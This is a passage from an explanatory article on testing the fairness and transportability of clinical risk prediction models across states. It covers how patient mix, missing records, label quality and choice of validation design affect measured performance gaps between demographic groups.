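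| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk that gets a place | 50% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, group A | 60% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, group B | 17% | 47% |
| Gap in sensitivity | 43 points | 31 points |

In State 1, the many high-risk patients in group A fill the program. State 2 has fewer of them, so patients at 30% risk also get in, and sensitivity rises in both groups. The sensitivity gap between the groups narrows by 12 points, even though the model and the patients within each group are the same in both states.

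Choosing a new threshold to maximize an overall score on the test data can have a similar effect, because the largest group influences the choice most. Researchers can check for this by also computing the gap at the threshold from the development state.

### What the model learned, and what the labels mean

If patients within each group are similar across states, a fixed model's fairness gap stays the same in a new state, whether the model is good or bad. The population mix of the development state matters when researchers build a separate model in each state or swap the development and test states.

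For example, suppose a set of symptoms carries a 10% risk in group A and a 30% risk in group B, and the model does not use group as a predictor. If 90% of the development patients with these symptoms are from group A, the model will predict a risk of 12%. If half are from group A, it will predict 20%. If the threshold for flagging patients is 20%, the first model misses every group B patient who has these symptoms and goes on to have the outcome. The second flags all of them, but also flags everyone in group A with the same symptoms, whose risk is only 10%. The share of Black members differs between the Waymark populations in Washington and Virginia by nearly as much as the group shares in this example.

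Underrepresentation does not always lead to worse predictions. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) examine cases of both kinds in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a harmless case, in which the same characteristics carry the same risk in every group, so a model trained on enough white men would work for everyone. A representative sample matters most when the same characteristics carry different risks, as in the example above.

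The group labels can also cover different people in different states. "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and Hmong descent, and "Hispanic" includes people of Mexican, Cuban and Puerto Rican descent, in proportions that vary widely across the country. If a model's sensitivity is 85% in one part of a group and 55% in the rest, the group's overall sensitivity is 79% in a state where the first part accounts for 80% of the outcomes, and 61% in a state where it accounts for 20%. If the reference group's sensitivity is 80% in both states, the gap is 1 percentage point in the first state and 19 in the second.

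The age mix within a racial group can also change a fairness figure. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) examines CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Among Black women, 9% of those over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. Among white women, the figures were 7% and 15%. If Black patients are younger in one state than in another, the amount of disease among them will therefore differ between the two states. Splitting each racial group by age would help, but the resulting groups can be very small.

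### When records are less complete for one group

People who struggle to get care have fewer of their illnesses on record. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared medical records with patients' own reports for 134,513 participants in All of Us, a federal research program. More than half had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the previous year, and these participants were more likely to be young, female, Black or Hispanic. For 29 of 37 conditions, they were more likely than other participants to report a condition missing from their records. Among participants who reported hypertension, it was missing from the records of 47% of those with access problems and 41% of those without.

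Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes over two years. Its sensitivity was 66.4% for people with no access problems, 58.2% for those with cost problems and 57.0% for those who had delayed care, although the AUC did not differ significantly between the groups. Adding patients' own reports of their conditions to the model raised sensitivity in the group with cost problems to 69.4%, so missing information seems to have caused much of the gap. Moving such a model to a state where group B has more trouble getting care would probably widen the gap for B, even if B's true health were the same in both states.

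As in most studies of medical records, the outcome here also came from the records, so anyone with undiagnosed diabetes counted as not having it. Missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 200 patients in group B have a disease and the model flags 140 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. Doctors never diagnose 50 of the 200, and the model fails to flag 40 of those 50, because people who rarely see a doctor have little in their records to raise their predicted risk. The data then contain 150 patients with the disease, 130 of them flagged, for a sensitivity of 87%. In a state with better care, the same model would look worse for group B.

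Bernhardt and colleagues raised a related problem in response to a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had trained models on three sets of chest X-rays. The models labeled sick patients "no finding" more often in underserved groups, and the researchers concluded that the models underdiagnosed these groups. But the training and test images came from random splits of the same datasets. If doctors had underdiagnosed one group, the training and test labels would be wrong in the same way. A model that reproduced the doctors' mistakes might then show no gap because it agreed with the test labels, while a model that classified the images correctly would show a gap. Testing in another state can break this agreement if doctors there make different mistakes, but the new labels may also be wrong.

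### Should an optimal model perform equally well in every group?

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even with perfect data. They consider a model that gives every patient the correct risk given the available information, so no other model could do better with that information. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, the model's average performance will still generally differ between them, as it did in the State 2 example above. They examined several ways groups can differ, and optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. They expect such gaps to be common because unequal living conditions produce real differences in health.

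They propose computing each gap a second time while controlling for a variable. The analyst weights the whole test population to match group B's distribution of that variable, then compares the weighted result with B's own. If the gap disappears, the variable explains it. In the State 2 example, weighting everyone to match group B's predicted risks (80% at 0.10 and 20% at 0.30) gives a sensitivity of 43%, the same as B's own, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap.

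Which variable to use depends on how the groups differ:

| Control variable | When it should remove the difference |
|---|---|
| Patient characteristics | The same characteristics carry the same risk in every group, and the model either ignores group membership or is optimal |
| Outcome | Patients with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics in every group, as do those without it, and the model ignores group membership |
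| Predicted risk | The model's predictions are the best possible for every group |

The outcome control requires a model that ignores group membership, because a model that uses it will assign different risks to patients with the same symptoms. In the previous section's diagnostic example, the same symptoms meant a 50% risk where a fifth of patients had the disease and a 67% risk where a third did. If those two populations were groups in one state, a 60% threshold would flag patients with these symptoms only in the group where the disease was more common.

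Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Census Bureau survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the recorded characteristics accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. The characteristics generally did not account for the difference when they predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved predictions for nearly every group. Evidently, people with the same recorded characteristics had different probabilities of coverage depending on their group.

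Controlling for differences between groups can also hide a model's faults. Suppose patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group, but a model that ignores group membership predicts badly for young patients, and group B is young. Controlling for characteristics would remove the gap between groups, because the model is just as bad for young people in group A. Controlling for predicted risk can hide faults too. A model that gave everyone in group B the group's average risk would pass, even though it couldn't distinguish B's sick patients from its healthy ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighborhood and ignores their credit histories. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the controlled results alongside the ordinary ones. They also assume that the data represent the intended patients and that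 the labels are correct, but the evidence on access to care gives reason to doubt this.

Others hold that a gap harms patients whatever its cause. In State 2, the model misses 80 of the 140 patients in group B who have the outcome, but only 50 of 200 in group A. The model is well calibrated, but that does not help those 80 patients. Petersen and colleagues write that equitable care requires addressing differences in performance, whether the model does worse than it could in one group or the task is harder there. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, an ethics framework from March 2025, calls for ethical scrutiny of every difference, even one that favors a disadvantaged group, though it does not give them all equal weight. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, from May 2026, warns that biased models can lead to unequal treatment and then to unequal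 health.

Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause, but argue that without knowing the cause, researchers can't tell whether a model is biased or how to fix it. New thresholds or reweighted training data can correct for differences in age or prevalence, but mislabeled images may need new labels. According to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agreed with several of these criticisms but maintained that the biases in the datasets must be dealt with before clinics use the models.

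The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an optimal model is optimal only for the information it has. Suppose the 800 patients in group B at 10% risk are really 640 people at 5% and 160 people at 30%, and a blood test could tell them apart. With the test result, the model would flag the 160 higher-risk people, and B's sensitivity would rise from 43% to 77%. Pfohl and colleagues would be right that the original model had made the best use of its data, but the gap would still be worth acting on, as their critics argue. Zink and colleagues achieved something similar just by asking patients about their health. Where no better information exists, the only way to close the gap is to flag more low-risk people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to, since a needless phone call does much less harm than a needless biopsy.

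### When the minority group scores higher

A gap that favors a minority group can also mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which surgery patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions months later. The data covered 24,040 patients at the University of Michigan, 89% of them white and fewer than 5% Black. The researchers expected the model to do worse for Black patients because there were so few of them and earlier research had found that they have less access to opioids. Instead, its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.97) and 0.86 for white patients (0.85 to 0.88).

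The researchers suspected upstream bias, which enters the data before anyone trains a model, for example through unequal care or inconsistent measurement. Black patients in the study varied more in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighborhood disadvantage. A wider range of risk makes patients easier to rank, which raises the AUC.

To test this, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two most similar white patients, based on gender and the predictors from two opioid models. They then ran the original model on the matched patients. The AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and to 0.89 with two, and neither figure differed significantly from the 0.93 for Black patients. Most other measures followed the same pattern. The exception was the false positive rate, which was higher in Black patients, possibly because long-term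 opioid use was more common among them (26%, compared with 20% in white patients).

A second model, for patients who had not recently taken opioids, had an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for white patients. The original difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075), so this model adds little evidence.

After matching, the gap in the first model shrank from about 0.07 to between 0.04 and 0.05, so more than half of it remained. It lost statistical significance partly because matching left far fewer white patients to compare. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that differences in patient characteristics can explain much of the gap, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

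Matching also cannot show why the characteristics differ. If Black patients reported more pain because doctors had undertreated them, the bias would be upstream, but if they had different illnesses, it might not be bias. The researchers describe the results as consistent with upstream bias, not as proof of it. They still recommend that anyone who reports AUC by group add a matched analysis, since some fairness checks assume the model performs worse for the group with the lower AUC. In this study, white patients had the lower AUC partly because more of them were at uniformly low risk, which is better for the patients. In a state where Black patients' risks varied less, the same model could have a lower AUC for them than for white patients without becoming less accurate for a given kind of patient.

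## Choosing the split: random, one state held out, or every state in turn

Researchers with records from several states can split the patients at random, hold out one state for testing, or hold out each state in turn. They can also build the model on all the patients and test it later on new ones. These designs test different things, so a model can do well under one and still have a problem that would show up under another.

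| Design | Question it answers | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | How well does this model work on other patients from the same places? | Fewer patients to build the model on | Gives no evidence about an unseen state, and is erratic in small samples |
| Bootstrap or ordinary cross-validation | How well does this way of building a model work in the same places? | Many rebuilds of the model | Gives no evidence about an unseen state |
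| One state held out | How well does a model from elsewhere work in this state? | The loss of that state's patients for building the model | One result can pass for a verdict on every other state |
| Internal-external cross-validation | How much does performance vary among unseen states? | One rebuild per state | Covers only states similar to those in the data |
| Later validation on new data | Does the finished model work for a named population? | New data, and a wait for outcomes | Convenient data may not match that population |

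### Random splits and the bootstrap

Collins and colleagues used their trauma trial data to show the problems with a random split. They drew samples of different sizes, built a model on 70% of each and tested it on the other 30%. In small samples, the AUC on the test patients was too low and varied widely. In very large samples, the AUC was right, but there was so little overfitting that the split served no purpose. Researchers can also repeat a random split until they get a result they like.

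The bootstrap lets analysts use every patient to build the model. They draw a random sample from the data with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model on that sample and score it on both the sample and the original data. The difference estimates how much overfitting inflates the model's score. They repeat this about 500 times and subtract the average difference from the score of the model built on everyone. In Collins and colleagues' simulation, this came closer to the model's true performance than splitting did. Ordinary cross-validation, which divides patients at random into five or ten parts and tests a model on each part after building it from the rest, usually does about as well.

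Like a random split, both methods put patients from every state into the development and test data, so neither tests the model on a state left out of the development data.

### One held-out state is a single draw

The result from one held-out state has three components:

observed gap = average gap across states + this state's departure from the average + sampling error

Testing more patients in the state shrinks the sampling error but does nothing to separate the other two. Suppose researchers have data from eight states, and the gap in sensitivity between groups A and B would come out as follows in each state if they held it out:

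| State held out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity (points) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

A team would report a fair model if it held out only State 1, but a serious problem if it held out only State 8. It could not tell from that result alone that it had picked an extreme state. If it tried several states and published only one result, readers could not tell either.

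Analysts also cannot tell from one held-out state which difference mattered, because its patients, care and records may all differ from those of the other states. If they hold out many states in turn, they can at least check whether the performance gap tends to be larger where, for example, records are less complete.

*Developing and validating a machine-learning algorithm to predict opioid overdose* (Lo-Ciganic, Donohue and colleagues, 2022) shows both the value and the limits of testing a model in a second state. The study used insurance claims from Medicaid members who had filled at least one opioid prescription. Its model, developed from 284 candidate predictors, estimated the risk of a hospital or emergency visit for overdose in the next three months. The researchers built the model on Pennsylvania data from 2013 to 2016, then tested it on later Pennsylvania data and on Arizona data.

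| | Pennsylvania, 2017–18 | Arizona, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 318,585 | 391,959 |
| Members with an overdose in the period | 0.85% | 0.61% |
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.828 (0.822 to 0.834) | 0.817 (0.807 to 0.826) |
| Members in high-risk groups | 22.4% | 10% |
| Share of overdoses in high-risk groups | 73% | 55% |

The AUC was 0.841 on held-back patients from the original Pennsylvania data, 0.013 lower on later Pennsylvania data, and 0.024 lower in Arizona. Having both tests is useful because the later Pennsylvania data show how much performance can change within the same state.

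The AUC was only slightly lower in Arizona than in the later Pennsylvania data, but the share of overdoses that occurred in the high-risk groups was 18 percentage points lower. The model may not have been much worse at ranking people in Arizona. Arizona had fewer overdoses, and the share of its members in the high-risk groups was less than half as large. A fixed threshold usually identifies a smaller share of cases in a lower-risk population. Sparser claims records in Arizona could have had the same effect, and one comparison is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

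The study's abstract gives no results by race, so the overall figures don't show whether the overdoses the model missed in Arizona were spread evenly across racial groups or were mostly in one group. In their commentary on the study, *Opportunities for opioid overdose prediction*, Allen and Cerdá (2022) called the result promising because the two states differ in demographics and drug policy. They also asked for tests in the South, the Midwest and on the Pacific Coast, where patients and the drug supply also differ.

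### Holding out every state in turn

Internal-external cross-validation uses the same data to produce one result per state. The steps are:

1. Set aside every patient from one state.
2. Build the model on the remaining states, repeating every step from scratch. This includes filling in missing values, choosing predictors, tuning the model and setting the threshold.
3. Apply the model to the state set aside. Calculate the AUC, calibration, sensitivity and false positive rate, both overall and for each demographic group, with a standard error for each figure.
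4. Put that state back, set aside the next one, and continue until every state has been out once.
5. Combine the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates both the average and how much the states truly differ.
6. Build the final model on all the patients.

The final model learns from every state's patients. But the test scores come from the models in step 2, each built without one state. If one state supplies much of the data, the model built without it may be noticeably worse than the final one. *Leakage-Controlled and Survey-Weighted Machine Learning for Neonatal Mortality Risk Prediction*, a July 2026 study of newborn deaths in three Indian states, had this problem. With Bihar held out, the model caught most deaths there but raised a great many false alarms. Bihar differed from the other two states, but it also supplied the most data, so removing it changed the model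 as well as the test.

Holding out a state can also make a fairness gap look too large. If most of the Black patients in a dataset live in one state, holding it out removes most of them from the development data, and the gap measured in that state may be larger than the final model's. Analysts can check for this by comparing each state's gap with the number of patients from the smaller group who remained in the development data when that state was held out.

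Step 3 also requires a decision about baseline risk. A model built on several states may give each one its own intercept, the term that raises or lowers predicted risk for everyone in that state, but a new state has no intercept yet. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* describes three options: fitting the intercept to outcomes in the held-out state, calculating it from the state's known outcome rate, or using the average intercept of the other states. The first two show how the model would perform after local adjustment, and the third shows how it would perform without it. The choice also affects fairness results, because changing the intercept moves patients in both groups across the threshold, usually in unequal numbers.

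### What to expect in the next state

Random-effects meta-analysis treats the true result in each state as a draw from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The observed results vary more than the true ones because they also contain sampling error. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of cardiovascular models, recommends this approach because it separates the two sources of variation. Each state's weight is 1 / (SE² + τ²), where SE is the standard error of its result, so a large state counts for more than a small one, but its weight cannot exceed 1/τ².

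Published studies mostly pool the AUC and measures of calibration, but the calculation works equally well for a fairness gap. In each state, the standard error of a gap in sensitivity is

SE = √[ s(A) × (1 − s(A)) / n(A) + s(B) × (1 − s(B)) / n(B) ]

where s is a group's sensitivity and n is the number of its patients who had the outcome. With a sensitivity of 80% among 400 such patients in group A and 70% among 100 in group B, the standard error is 5 points. Most of it comes from group B.

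If all eight states in the example have a standard error of 5 points, their weights are equal and the average gap is 10 points. The variance of the eight observed gaps in the table is about 44. Sampling error accounts for 5² = 25 of that, or more than half. The remaining 19 comes from real differences between states, so τ is about 4.3 points.

The average has a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 points. This interval describes the average across states, and adding more states would make it narrower. A hospital in a ninth state needs a prediction interval, which covers the likely result in a single new state:

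μ ± t × √[ τ² + (standard error of μ)² ]

The multiplier t depends on the number of states, and for eight it is about 2.45. The prediction interval runs from −2 to 22 points. On average the model clearly misses more patients in group B, but in the next state the gap could be negligible or twice the average. (The interval is for the state's true gap. A small test there would add sampling error of its own.)

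Using only a few states makes the prediction interval very wide. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide, gives the example of HIV models that researchers tested by leaving out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in turn. With three places, the t multiplier for the interval is 12.7, so the interval would be of little use. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart failure study with 871,687 people in 225 English general practices. That is enough to estimate variation between practices well, but analysts have to hold out whole states to say anything about a new state.

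Some models perform very differently from one group of patients to another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might therefore predict four times as many deaths as occurred, or about half as many.

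A prediction interval also assumes that the new state resembles a random draw from the same distribution as the others. Most of the training data in Kaushal and colleagues' count came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and an interval calculated from those three states may not apply to Mississippi.

### ISARIC 4C: eight regions in turn, then a ninth

In one of the largest examples, *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) studied 74,944 adults with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 at 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. Their model uses 11 facts available at admission, such as age, oxygen level and breathing rate, to predict whether a patient will need breathing support or critical care, or die in the hospital. In the study, 43% of patients had at least one of these outcomes.

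The researchers divided the patients among nine health service regions. They held out eight of the regions in turn, with 66,705 patients in all, and kept the 8,239 patients in London for a separate test. (Collins and colleagues mistakenly describe the rotation as covering all nine regions.) The AUC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the eight regions and was 0.77 in London.

Calibration varied more. The researchers measured calibration-in-the-large, which is zero when the model predicts the right number of outcomes, positive when it predicts too few and negative when it predicts too many. It was 0.15 in Wales, 0.00 in London and −0.19 in both Scotland and South West England. On the log-odds scale usually used for this measure, −0.19 means that when the model predicts a 43% risk, the true risk is about 38%. The researchers would have seen no sign that calibration varied if they had held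 out only London, and they might have concluded that the model generally overestimates risk if they had held out only Scotland.

The average across the eight regions was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.09. Wales, Scotland and South West England all fall outside that interval, which would be strange if it described individual regions. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, reanalyzed the results to obtain prediction intervals for a new region:

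| | Average | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.746 to 0.775 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | −0.253 to 0.235 |

The two intervals are nearly the same for the AUC, but for calibration the prediction interval is more than twice as wide as the other. Where the model predicts a 43% risk, the true risk in a new region could be from about 37% to 49%. A hospital there could rely on the model's ranking of patients but would need to check the predicted risks.

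Gupta and colleagues refitted the model in each round but chose its 11 predictors only once, keeping those that proved useful in more than half of the eight regions. The choice therefore drew on data from every region, including the one held out for testing in each round. With so many patients and so few predictors, this probably made little difference, and the London result, which doesn't have this problem, is consistent with the others.

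The team's research network also used the last design in the table. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* tested the finished model on 76,588 new patients admitted to hospitals in all nine regions between August 2020 and February 2021. The average AUC was again 0.76, and calibration-in-the-large was −0.04. This is good evidence that the model still worked in Britain during the pandemic's second wave, but not that it would work in another country's health system.

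The study is weaker evidence about fairness. About 83% of the original patients with a recorded ethnicity were white and 4% were Black, and ethnicity was missing for 11% of all patients. The main results give the AUC by region, not by ethnic group, so they don't show how much any gap between groups varied.

### Keeping the held-out state out

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If analysts prepare the data from all the states together before starting the rotation, information from the held-out state leaks into the model or into that state's own test.

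Outcome information most commonly leaks into test data when analysts fill in missing values. They usually estimate a missing blood pressure from everything else they know about the patient. In development data, this should include the outcome, because leaving it out weakens the relation between blood pressure and the outcome. But if they also use the outcome in test data, patients who died will tend to be given blood pressures typical of people who die, and the model will then appear to predict their deaths. A clinic could not fill in values this way because it does not yet know who will die. The leak is also likely to inflate measured accuracy most where records are least complete, so if group B has more missing data than group A, it could make a real gap between them look smaller.

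Tsang and Kor (2026), in *Development and Internal Validation of a Multivariable Prognostic Model for Sustained Remission*, predicted which of 4,117 older adults in China would recover from depressive symptoms, and tested the model by holding out groups of provinces. But they filled in missing values beforehand, using the outcome and data from every province, and they acknowledge that their results depend on this. It probably distorted the results only slightly, because most of the missing values were earlier symptom scores, and the AUC was 0.764 among the 2,645 people who had those scores, compared with 0.755 for everyone.

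Their choice of groups matters more for judging how much results vary between provinces. They assigned 27 provinces at random to five groups, and the AUC in those groups ranged from 0.728 to 0.782. Each group averages over five or six provinces, so high and low results partly cancel out. If the provinces were of equal size and their true results varied independently, the group averages would vary less than half as much as the provinces themselves. The range is therefore a poor guide to what to expect in a single new province.

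Choosing predictors or tuning the model on all the data causes a similar leak. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of 308 models, found that developers had prevented it in only 25 of 110 cross-validated models and 9 of 38 bootstrapped ones, either by repeating these steps in every round or by fixing the predictors in advance.

Rebuilding a very large model for every state may be impractical. Kuo, Welberry and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic prediction of cardiovascular risk from linked primary care records*, plan to test heart disease models across regions of New South Wales, Australia, in a dataset with more than 4 million eligible people. They will rebuild their simpler regression models without each region in turn. For the transformer, a neural network that will process each patient's history as a sequence of events, they will only compare performance by region among patients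 kept out of training. Unless they also remove a region from the training data, the transformer will have been trained on other patients from that region. The test would then show how performance varies among regions represented in the training data, and performance in a new region could be worse.

### Is a geographic split worth making?

Collins and colleagues argue that holding out a region while developing a model is "rarely useful". The held-out patients could have improved the model, and a model trained on data from more places is more likely to work in a new one. Holding out each region in turn measures the variation between places and still allows the final model to be trained on all the patients. They make an exception for datasets so large that this rotation would take too much computing, because leaving out one or more regions then does little harm.

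They also report that some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation, a policy they call outdated and misinformed. They think it pushes researchers to test on whatever data are at hand, which often cover too few patients or the wrong ones. Van Calster and colleagues also question the policy, because researchers can satisfy it by reporting results only from the one place where the model did well.

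There is a case for journals requiring external validation when a model is first published. Developers can unintentionally inflate a model's measured performance in many ways, as the leaks above show, and such leaks are less likely when the test patients come from a separate source. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, which tested models across hospitals and four US regions, notes that the TRIPOD reporting guideline strongly recommends tests in other places, periods and populations. Collins and colleagues accept the need for such tests but want them done later, in separate studies that each focus on a particular population. However, those later studies often never happen. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that external validations are scarce, that journals show little interest in them, and that developers have little reason to publish unfavorable results. An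 early requirement may lead to a poor test, but without it a model may never be externally validated.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, reject the goal of a model that works everywhere. Many models depend on how a hospital operates as well as on its patients' biology. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records before using it. The hospital would then record the model's predictions without acting on them, adjust the model to local data, and repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use.

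Local testing is the best way to find out whether a model works in a given hospital now, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend it before any model goes into use. It is less suited to measuring fairness gaps. A hospital that sees 30 Black patients with the outcome in a year cannot estimate the model's sensitivity for them to within 10 points, however often it repeats the test. Eight states together might have thousands of such patients. A hospital also gets local results only after it has chosen a model, whereas a prediction interval can help it choose. If every hospital adjusts the model to its own data, each ends up with a slightly different model whose fairness gaps no one else has measured.

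It is better to use these approaches in sequence than to choose between them. Rotation shows how much a gap tends to vary, and a local test then shows where one hospital falls within that range. For a local test of ISARIC 4C in London, Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate that standard precision targets would require 1,056 patients. The calibration target sets that number, since the AUC target alone would require 359. Separate results for each ethnic group would require many more patients.

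### When to hold out one state anyway

Most of the objections to a single held-out state apply to researchers who are building a new model and could have held out each state in turn, which is often not possible. A hospital that buys a commercial model cannot rebuild it without one state's data, and can only test the finished product. Privacy rules may prevent two states from combining their records, although each can run a model from the other. With data from only two states, rotation gives two results, one in each direction, which is too few to estimate variation between states. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, for instance, used Washington and Virginia because its authors' company already had data there.

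Holding out one state is also right when the aim is to learn how a model performs in that state. If Mississippi's Medicaid program is considering a model from elsewhere, the result in Mississippi matters more to it than the average of eight other states. A single holdout is also right for a final check, like the one in London, on a region not used in any earlier step.

Researchers sometimes hold out a place because it will be a hard test. *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, a November 2025 study of British patients, held out London because more of its patients belong to ethnic minorities, and reported the AUC for nine ethnic categories. Holding out London makes the results for small groups more precise, but it also removes many patients in those groups from the development data, so the model may do worse for them than one built on the whole country. Researchers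 can report the London test and then rebuild the model with London included, though the London result no longer strictly applies to the new model.

In all these cases, researchers should name the held-out state before they see any results, and give the reason for choosing it.

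## Comparing the states and counting each group before scoring

Before scoring a model on patients from another state, researchers should check how those patients differ from those used to develop it and how many in each group have the outcome. If they wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to look for differences only if the model did badly, and to call a small group's result unreliable only if it is unwelcome.

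### Tabulating patients by state and by group

The first check is a table with a column for each state and a row for each predictor, the outcome rate and the share of values missing. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, give one for a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They built the model on one dataset and tested it on three others. Some of the rows are:

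| | Development | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Have a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Abnormal D-dimer (a blood test for clotting) | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| Have cancer | 6% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Use oral contraceptives | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

In Test 1 the predictors nearly match the development data, but clots are less common. In Test 3 clots are about as common as in the development data, but the patients are different.

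A standardized difference puts all the rows on one scale. It is the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation within a dataset. For two proportions p and q it is

(p − q) / √[ (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / 2 ]

Between the development data and Test 2, the standardized difference is 0.48 for an abnormal D-dimer and 0.02 for the share of men (36% and 37%). A common rule of thumb is to look into anything above 0.1. In the Waymark data, the standardized difference between Virginia and Washington in recorded mental health disorders is 0.53. A p-value is less useful here, because in a dataset of several hundred thousand Medicaid members even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

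Researchers should then repeat the table within each demographic group, since two states can match overall but differ within groups. For example, blood pressure might be missing for 10% of patients in both states, but for 30% of Black patients in only one.

*Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma* (Mungle, Naderalvojoud and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the mix of patients can differ. The researchers trained a model at the University of Michigan to identify eye-clinic patients with glaucoma from their records and doctors' notes, then tested it at Stanford University in California. Of the 900 Michigan patients, 10% had glaucoma, compared with 23% of the 828 Stanford patients. The table describes the glaucoma patients in each group, with head counts calculated from the published percentages.

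| Patients with glaucoma | Michigan | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| White | 68% (about 62) | 43% (about 81) |
| Black | 21% (about 19) | Under 3% (5 at most) |
| Asian | 6.6% (6) | 34% (about 64) |

The Stanford data can therefore show how well the model finds glaucoma in Asian patients, of whom Michigan had very few, but they show almost nothing about Black patients. These are shares of the patients with glaucoma, not of everyone who visited the clinics, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease.

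### Checking that the labels match

The second check is whether both states record race, ethnicity and the outcome in the same way. SHADAC (2024), a health policy research center at the University of Minnesota, found 64 variations in the race options on state Medicaid application forms, with between 5 and 37 choices. States regroup the answers before sending them to the federal government, and this regrouping can introduce further differences.

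The federal Medicaid agency rates each state's race and ethnicity data on two criteria. One is the share of members with no race or ethnicity recorded. The other is how many of five categories differ by more than ten percentage points from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. SHADAC reports these ratings for 2023 data, counting Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia as states:

| Level of concern | Missing | Categories that differ | States | Examples |
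|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10% | None | 17 | Washington, Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Medium | Under 10% | 1 or 2 | 2 | Virginia, Kansas |
| Medium | 10% to 20% | 0 or 1 | 20 | Mississippi, California, Georgia |
| High | 10% to 20% | 2 or more | 4 | Arizona, Louisiana |
| High | 20% to 50% | Any number | 8 | New York, Massachusetts |
| Unusable | Over 50% | Any number | 1 | Utah |

The data have improved since 2019, when five states' data were unusable. But some of the apparent difference in racial mix between Washington and Virginia could come from Virginia's records, in which at least one category differs substantially from the survey.

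A good rating is also weak evidence about small groups. If a group makes up 8% of a state's members, the state could record all of them under another race and that group's category would still differ by less than ten points. The ratings cover only Medicaid files, so researchers who use hospital records have to make their own comparison. The categories may also change, since federal agencies have until 2029 to adopt new standards for collecting these data.

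Wrong group labels can change a measured fairness gap. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B in both states. The labels are right in the first state, but in the second, a fifth of the patients with the outcome who are labeled B belong to A. Measured sensitivity for B in the second state is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%, so the gap is 16 points there and 20 in the first state, although the model works equally well in both. Analysts sometimes fill in missing race with probabilities based on, for instance, surname and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that error rates weighted by such probabilities are biased unless the probabilities are accurate, and gives a way to estimate a plausible range for the bias.

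Outcome labels need the same scrutiny. In the glaucoma study, ophthalmologists at each university read every patient's record to decide who had the disease. Billing codes would have been much cheaper, but in the Michigan test data only 37% of the patients identified by the codes had glaucoma. If doctors in two states use such codes differently, a model can appear to perform worse in one state only because of the difference in billing.

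### Can a model tell the states apart?

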